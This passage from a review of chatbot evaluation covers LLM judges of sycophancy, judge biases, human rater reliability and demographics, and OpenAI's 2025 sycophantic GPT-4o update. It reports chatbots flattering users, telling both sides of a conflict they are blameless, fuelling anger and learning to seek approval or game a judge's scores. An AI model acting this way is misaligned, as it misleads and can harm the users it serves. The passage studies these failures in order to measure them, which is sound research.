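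To validate the judge, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators label 750 examples. The judge's kappa with the majority label was at least 0.65 on every behaviour. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used the same judge and rubrics on newer chatbots, but found much lower agreement between the judge and two annotators. On the replies where the annotators agreed, the judge's kappa with them was 0.35 for validation, 0.38 for indirect wording and 0.29 for accepting the user's view.

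The two annotators agreed on whether 83 of the replies accepted the user's view, and they flagged 25 of these as accepting it. The judge flagged 43. The published agreement rate implies that 24 of those 43 flags were wrong. The first study's annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, which probably brought their labels closer to the rubric. The chatbots and the type of request also differed between the studies. A judge that passes validation in one study therefore needs to be checked again when the chatbots or the type of request change.

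In one part of their study, Klem and Peters measured sycophancy without a judge. They described 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each person's side, and counted how often a chatbot told both people that they were not at fault. ChatGPT did so for 20% of conflicts through the developer interface and 45% through its public website. DeepSeek did so for 82% and 43%, respectively. This test needs no rubric because the two answers can't both be sincere verdicts on the same conflict, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy.

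A more basic problem is that acknowledging someone's feelings is often the right thing to do. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested ELEPHANT's validation check on 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence, but one reached a sound conclusion and the other flattered the user. They also wrote a prompt that made a model reply coldly to 200 requests, and scored all the replies with their own judge as well.

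| Replies | Flagged by ELEPHANT's validation check | Failed for sycophancy by the FIGS judge |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, with a sound conclusion | 100% | 0% |
| Warm, with flattery | 96% | 96% |
| Cold | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The validation check flagged warm replies whether or not they were flattering. In the paired replies, ELEPHANT's check for accepting the user's view flagged 88% of the flattering ones and 10% of the sound ones. But in a further test with six styles of reply, it flagged at least 70% of the replies in every style, including the five styles that reached sound conclusions. These results are stronger evidence against ELEPHANT's checks than for the FIGS judge, because the same researchers designed both that judge and the test replies.

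FIGS scores sycophancy separately from whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings and choices. 56.5% of the cold replies failed on acknowledgement. The earlier padlock answer would probably fail for sycophancy, and the answer about poor concentration would probably fail for lack of acknowledgement.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with a simulated user who pressures a chatbot over five exchanges. On examples held back for testing, the weighted kappa between the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, and human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement. Agreement between people was about 0.60 on both.

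Pulipaka and colleagues then told eight recent chatbots to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for sycophancy but rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for acknowledgement. Sycophancy failures fell and acknowledgement failures rose in all eight chatbots, though the rise was statistically significant for only five. A judge that scored only sycophancy would have given all eight much better scores.

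### Biases and how to check for them

An LLM judge can also react to features unrelated to a response's quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of response minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always prefers the same kind.

| Bias | Difference between the responses | Scores of five judges | Check |
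|---|---|---|---|
| Order | None | At most 0.04 | Ask twice with the order reversed, and record a tie if the verdicts differ |
| Length | One was nearly three times as long | −0.12 to 0.44 | Test the judge on pairs that differ only in length |
| Formatting | One used markdown (such as headings and lists), the other plain prose | 0.10 to 0.76 | Remove the formatting before judging |

These judges showed almost no order bias, the bias that researchers have discussed most. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), however, describes models as overwhelmingly preferring the first option, so the problem may depend on the model, and reversing the order is an easy precaution. Length affected the judgments of Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models, but GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter response.

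Formatting had the largest effect. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The questions were general, but the same bias could lead a judge to choose a bulleted list of coping strategies over a plain sentence of condolence. Length can also affect social ratings. Deng and colleagues found that two chatbots with long, repetitive replies received inflated scores for specificity and engagement.

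Combining a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and reversed order raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The same combination brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71% agreement, the highest of any setup Soumik tested, with a kappa of 0.55. It made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judges may also favour their own output. This is hard to measure because a model's own text may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings of the same responses helps to separate bias from quality. In the study of hostile users, GPT-4o gave its own replies the highest scores, but those scores exceeded the human ratings by about as much as its scores for other chatbots did. Its lead over the next-best chatbot was also similar whether the judge was GPT-4o (0.52 points) or Gemini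 (0.46 points). Self-preference therefore seems to have been weak in that study. Researchers who choose a judge from another developer should still check for bias towards particular model families, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists as a known problem.

A language model can be too lenient a judge in one task and too strict in another. In *NormGenesis*, GPT-4o gave the Korean conversations that followed a norm an average of 5.00 for naturalness, while people gave them 4.25. But the same model was too strict when it flagged replies for Klem and Peters. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* links inconsistent strictness to vague rubrics and recommends calibrating the judge against human experts and letting it answer "Unknown".

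FIGS makes its rubric more precise by including a test for acknowledgement. The judge checks whether the reply would still address this particular person if its warm words were removed. A reply that says "I'm so sorry" and then gives standard advice would fail.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the rubric. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test in which a chatbot answers questions on mathematics and medicine and a user then disputes its answers. GPT-4o judged 93 of 400 items sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same prompt and the same answers, judged 40 sycophantic, and only 29 items received that label from both. These questions had reference answers to check against. Models that judge manners have no standard as firm, and many published results on social quality still rely on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

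### When the judge and the chatbot share their norms

The checks above can find errors that vary between judges, but not errors that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives evidence of a shared error. Language models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and then LLM judges and people rated samples of that behaviour. The LLM judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-descriptions, but the human ratings did not. Response length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the difference. A panel of LLM judges, like the three models whose verdicts *FEEL* combines, could therefore agree closely and still share an error.

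The risk is highest when models fill several roles in one study. In *NormGenesis*, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and GPT-4o, from the same developer, scored them. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's first drafts in Korean often misused honorifics, the forms that mark respect for the listener, or mixed formal and casual speech. They corrected this with expert-revised examples. If GPT-4o handles honorifics as poorly, it could score a rude draft as polite, and a second judge with similar training might give it the same score.

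Shared training could also lead judges to overrate flattery. Developers train assistants on collections of replies that people preferred, and Cheng and colleagues found that such collections reward socially sycophantic replies. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. A judge trained on similar preferences may fail to penalize a chatbot that over-validates its users.

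Training a chatbot on the judge's scores would make this worse, because the chatbot would learn to produce whatever gets high scores, even where the judge is wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore ask developers to use FIGS only for testing. Even then, someone has to compare the judge's scores with ratings from people who know the relevant norms, which for Korean honorifics means Korean speakers.

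## Human raters: whose judgement, and how reliable

Researchers check classifiers and LLM judges against human ratings, so those ratings have to measure social appropriateness. Suppose a user writes, "I yelled at my mum for forgetting my birthday. She had it coming," and a chatbot responds, "She did! You deserve so much better." The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Who answers | Rating |
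|---|---|---|
| Does the response make sense here? | A reader | 5 |
| Do you like the response? | The user | 5 |
| Is this a proper thing to say to someone who has just yelled at their mother? | A reader | 2 |

All three ratings can be sincere and correct. A developer who asked only the first two questions would give the response full marks. If raters were asked only "How good is this response?", each would have to decide which of the three questions to answer.

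### Ways to collect ratings

On a rating scale, a strict person's 3 may mean the same as a lenient person's 4. Researchers can standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This makes systems easier to compare, but a standardised rating shows only whether a response was better or worse than what the rater usually saw, not whether it was acceptable. Standardising also removes differences in strictness that come from different ideas of good manners.

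A paired comparison largely avoids the problem of strictness, but the wording of the question still matters. Kim and colleagues asked which response was more "respectful, kind, and polite" and, separately, which was more relevant and coherent. If they had asked only which response was better, raters would have differed in how they weighed manners against relevance. In the birthday example, raters would probably choose "It hurts to be forgotten. Did she say what happened?" as the more appropriate response, but they might like another response more.

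Yes-or-no questions can cover specific faults. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, based on 16 questions about matters such as serious harm, hatred and misinformation. If a rater answered yes to any of them, the rating counted as unsafe. This rule catches many kinds of fault, but a single mistaken yes is enough to make a harmless conversation count as unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered yes 2% of the time on each question, independently, would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

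Raters can either read a finished conversation or take part in it. Those who take part know what they meant and how the response felt, but each conversation has only one such rater, whereas dozens of readers can judge the same response. Test chats also seldom reach the situations where manners matter most, since few paid workers will announce a bereavement or insult their foreign neighbours. A user whom the chatbot has flattered may also be less likely than a reader to object.

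### A method that gives the same result twice

Ratings from live conversations have often been unreliable. The organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, discarded theirs because many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or did not follow the instructions. Ji, Graham and colleagues developed a method to make such ratings reliable, described in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022).

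Each worker held six conversations of at least ten messages, five with real systems and one with a deliberately bad chatbot that gave random replies with some of the words swapped. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements about whether the chatbot was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive, on topic and obviously a machine. The researchers dropped every worker who did not rate the bad chatbot significantly lower than the real systems, then standardised the remaining ratings and averaged them for each system.

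This check requires workers to notice nonsense, but not to agree with one another. It catches people who give everything a high score, whom a check based on good examples would miss. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed.

The researchers then repeated the whole exercise. The overall scores of the ten systems correlated at 0.969 between the two runs, even though workers chose their own topics. Part of this high correlation comes from a wide gap between six better systems and four weaker ones. Among the six better systems, the published scores correlate at about 0.82, which is still good. For 82% of pairs of systems, the two runs also gave the same result on whether one system was significantly better than the other.

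Every overlap score correlated negatively with these ratings: −0.32 for METEOR, −0.71 for BLEU-1, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.88 for BLEU-4. If the ten systems were independent, a correlation beyond 0.63 in either direction would be unlikely to arise by chance, but they were five designs, each with and without an invented personality. A likely reason for the negative correlations is that the two best designs pick replies that people wrote, while the two weakest generate their own and tend to use common words, which often occur in references too. FED, which uses no reference, had a correlation of 0.59 at best.

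None of the seven statements concerns manners, so the 0.969 shows that people can rate general quality repeatably but leaves open whether they can do so for social quality. Ji and colleagues encourage others to change the statements, and a developer could add "The chatbot treated me with respect". The quality check would need to change too, because a worker who ignored manners could still pass it by spotting random replies. The developer could test attention to manners by adding a second bad chatbot that makes sense but is rude, if workers agreed beforehand to talk to it.

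### What low agreement means

Averages over hundreds of conversations can be stable even when individual raters often differ. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity in the Meena study, and 0.49 for the safety labels in ProsocialDialog. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) reports 0.43 for politeness ratings of office emails. These figures come from different scales and mixes of items, so they don't show which quality is easiest to judge.

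They also don't show why raters disagreed. Imagine two large panels that each label 100 responses as acceptable or rude:

- **Shared norms, careless raters.** Everyone has the same idea of rudeness, and 20 responses are rude by that standard. Each rater mislabels one response in ten at random.
- **Different norms, careful raters.** Half of the raters belong to one group and half to another. Both groups accept 65 responses and reject 5. The other 30 are acceptable to everyone in the first group and rude to everyone in the second.

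Alpha is 0.53 for both panels. Adding raters to the careless panel and taking a majority vote would recover the right labels. For the divided panel, there is no single right label for the 30 disputed responses, and the majority vote depends on who is recruited. The panel finds 5 rude responses if the first group supplies 60% of the raters, and 35 if the second group does.

ProsocialDialog contains a disagreement that looks like a difference in norms. A user says they want to cut ties with their grandmother and aunt, and one of three workers votes that the remark needs caution. The user then explains that the relatives cut them off after an abortion, and two of the three vote for caution. The worker who wrote the replies urges reconciliation because family should always be there for one another. Some readers would find that kind, and others would find it disrespectful to someone whose family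 had rejected them.

Researchers can partly separate the two causes of disagreement by asking people to rate the same response again a month later. People who change their labels were probably careless or unsure. If they repeat their answers and give reasons that others recognise, the disagreement is probably real. Removing raters who often differ from the rest is riskier, because an automatic rule would remove people with minority norms along with the careless. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, treated frequent disagreement as one warning sign of poor work, but they inspected each flagged rater's ratings by hand before removing anyone.

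### Whose norms count

*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a study of how well language models can predict individual people's perceptions of text, adopts a definition of politeness as behaviour that people *perceive* as appropriate to the interaction. By this definition, a politeness rating is incomplete without some information about the rater.

The 212 workers behind ProsocialDialog lived in the United States and Canada. Of those who answered a survey, 73% were White, 62% leaned liberal, 20% leaned conservative and 62% had no religion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour majority opinions, and released the individual votes as well as the combined labels. A system trained on this dataset learns what these workers considered prosocial, which may not suit a religious family in Texas or an office in Seoul.

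Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to show such differences. In the more detailed of its two parts, 123 US raters of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad replies. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most studies.

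Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have noticed breaches that others missed or applied rules that others don't share. In either case, a developer would get a very different failure rate depending on which set of labels they used.

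In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 found this unsafe, 35 found it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% found it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, and with so few people, the gap of 34 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60. It still shows that a small panel's verdict can depend heavily on who is on it. At these rates, a majority of five White raters would call the reply unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters.

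Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely to. Some of these groups are very small. For example, only ten raters identified as Indigenous.

The best evidence on politeness comes from Pei and Jurgens. They asked 506 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, to rate the politeness of 3,718 emails from 1 to 5 as if a colleague had sent them. Black raters scored the same emails 0.19 points higher than Asian raters. People with a college degree scored them 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school, and every older age group gave higher scores than the 18-to-25-year-olds, by up to 0.31 points. When other participants rewrote emails to be more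 polite, the average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The differences between groups are smaller than the effect of a deliberate change in tone, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

In a separate task, Black raters rated Reddit comments as more offensive than the other groups did, so they were not consistently more lenient, and a single correction for strictness would not work.

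These group differences may be less certain than they look. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings and three other collections. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for differences between comments but not for the habits of individual raters. Each person rated 50 comments, so a few strict people can make their whole group look strict. Once Maurer and colleagues allowed for this, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own. They didn't reanalyse the politeness ratings, but the original analysis of those had the same weakness. The method used in the reanalysis shrinks small effects towards zero, so it can't show that groups agree.

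The effects that remained came mostly from features of the text and combinations of rater and text. For instance, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a collection of toxicity ratings from several countries, people who thought it very important to protect the vulnerable gave different ratings from those who didn't. When the researchers split those raters into two similar groups of equal size, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

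A balanced panel is worth having, but developers can't use a rater's age and race to predict how that person will judge a response. Maurer and colleagues recommend collecting extra ratings where people are likely to differ, for example by asking many women to rate slurs aimed at women. Developers can then report the distribution of ratings, such as "59% of raters objected, including 36% of White and 70% of Black raters", which is more useful than the label "unsafe".

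A developer who has a distribution of ratings still has to decide whether to allow the response. A majority rule lets the largest group decide. Blocking everything that any group dislikes could produce a chatbot that refuses to discuss religion, politics or anyone's family. It seems reasonable to let fewer objections block a remark when they come from the people it concerns, but that is a moral choice, and developers should state it openly.

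### Approval is not appropriateness

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its automatic tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

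OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release checks. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the checks included none of that work. The company chose to trust users' approval over testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

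The update had also been trained partly on approval, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the user test also relied partly on approval, it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to seek it.

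In this case, asking more users whether they liked the model would not have solved the problem, because they were answering a different question. But the case doesn't prove that testers' hunches should outrank user data, since neither account records how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

Users' next actions are an even less direct measure than a thumbs-up. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used such reactions to improve BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million of its messages to predict how a user would react. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate responses for each context, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Crowd workers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled each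 response for faults.

| Desired reaction from the user | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost. The version that aimed for long replies had the largest lead, but it was also unfriendly more often than the original. An angry reply can also be long, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this version may have provoked people into answering.

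The evidence on unfriendliness is weak. The percentages appear to come from 200 responses per version, so the rise from 9.0% to 12.5% would be only seven responses. The researchers report that GPT-3.5 matched their own labels over 90% of the time, but when only 9% of responses are unfriendly, a judge that never labelled a response unfriendly would be right 91% of the time. The drop in controversial responses when the chatbot aimed for joy is larger and harder to attribute to chance. But a grieving user doesn't need a joyful exchange, and the researchers point out that a chatbot that always tries to cheer people up may avoid serious subjects.

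### Cost and a workable sampling plan

Ji and colleagues spent at most $250 per run, or $25 per system. They kept costs this low by paying workers 99 cents for six conversations, which is about $1.50 an hour at the reported average of 6.7 minutes per conversation. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour. At that rate, Ji and colleagues' first run would have cost about $2,000 before platform fees, and the 43,050 ratings in the detailed part of DICES, at a median of two minutes each, about $17,000.

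Few developers can afford 100 raters per response for every version of a chatbot, but three to five can't show how opinion is divided. If 30% of users would object to a response, a random panel of three contains no objector about a third of the time. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the share who object is about 44 percentage points with 5 raters, 20 with 25 and 10 with 100. Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number for later research. Until there is a better answer, a developer could spend most of the money on disputed responses:

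1. Draw 200 contexts at random from ordinary use, and write or select 100 more that call for care, such as bereavement, prejudice, requests for approval and formal address. Report the two sets separately.
2. Generate one response to each context, and mix in some human replies and some from an older version, without telling the raters which is which.
3. Describe the relationship between the speakers. Ask whether the response makes sense, whether the rater would like to receive it and whether it is a proper thing to say, with "unsure" as an option and space for a reason.
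4. Have five people rate each response, drawn from groups that reflect the intended users and are likely to differ in their norms.
5. Pick 60 of the responses on which the five disagreed about propriety and 30 on which they agreed, all at random, and get 20 more ratings for each. The 30 help to show how many disputes the small panels missed.
6. Publish the distribution for each set and group, along with the rule for deciding which responses are unacceptable.

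At a minute per rating, the 300 new responses would take 25 hours to rate in the first round and 30 in the second. At $12 an hour, that comes to $660, plus platform fees and the cost of rating the comparison replies. Even 25 raters are too few to compare groups on a single response, so group comparisons should use the whole set of responses.

The plan's 200 everyday responses are too few to measure rare failures precisely. If raters find nothing wrong with any of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Reliably telling a version that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% would take about 430 responses from each. For rarer failures, a developer could have a classifier or an LLM judge search many more responses and use the human ratings to correct its estimates. Some of the people who check the responses it flags should know the relevant norms from their own lives.
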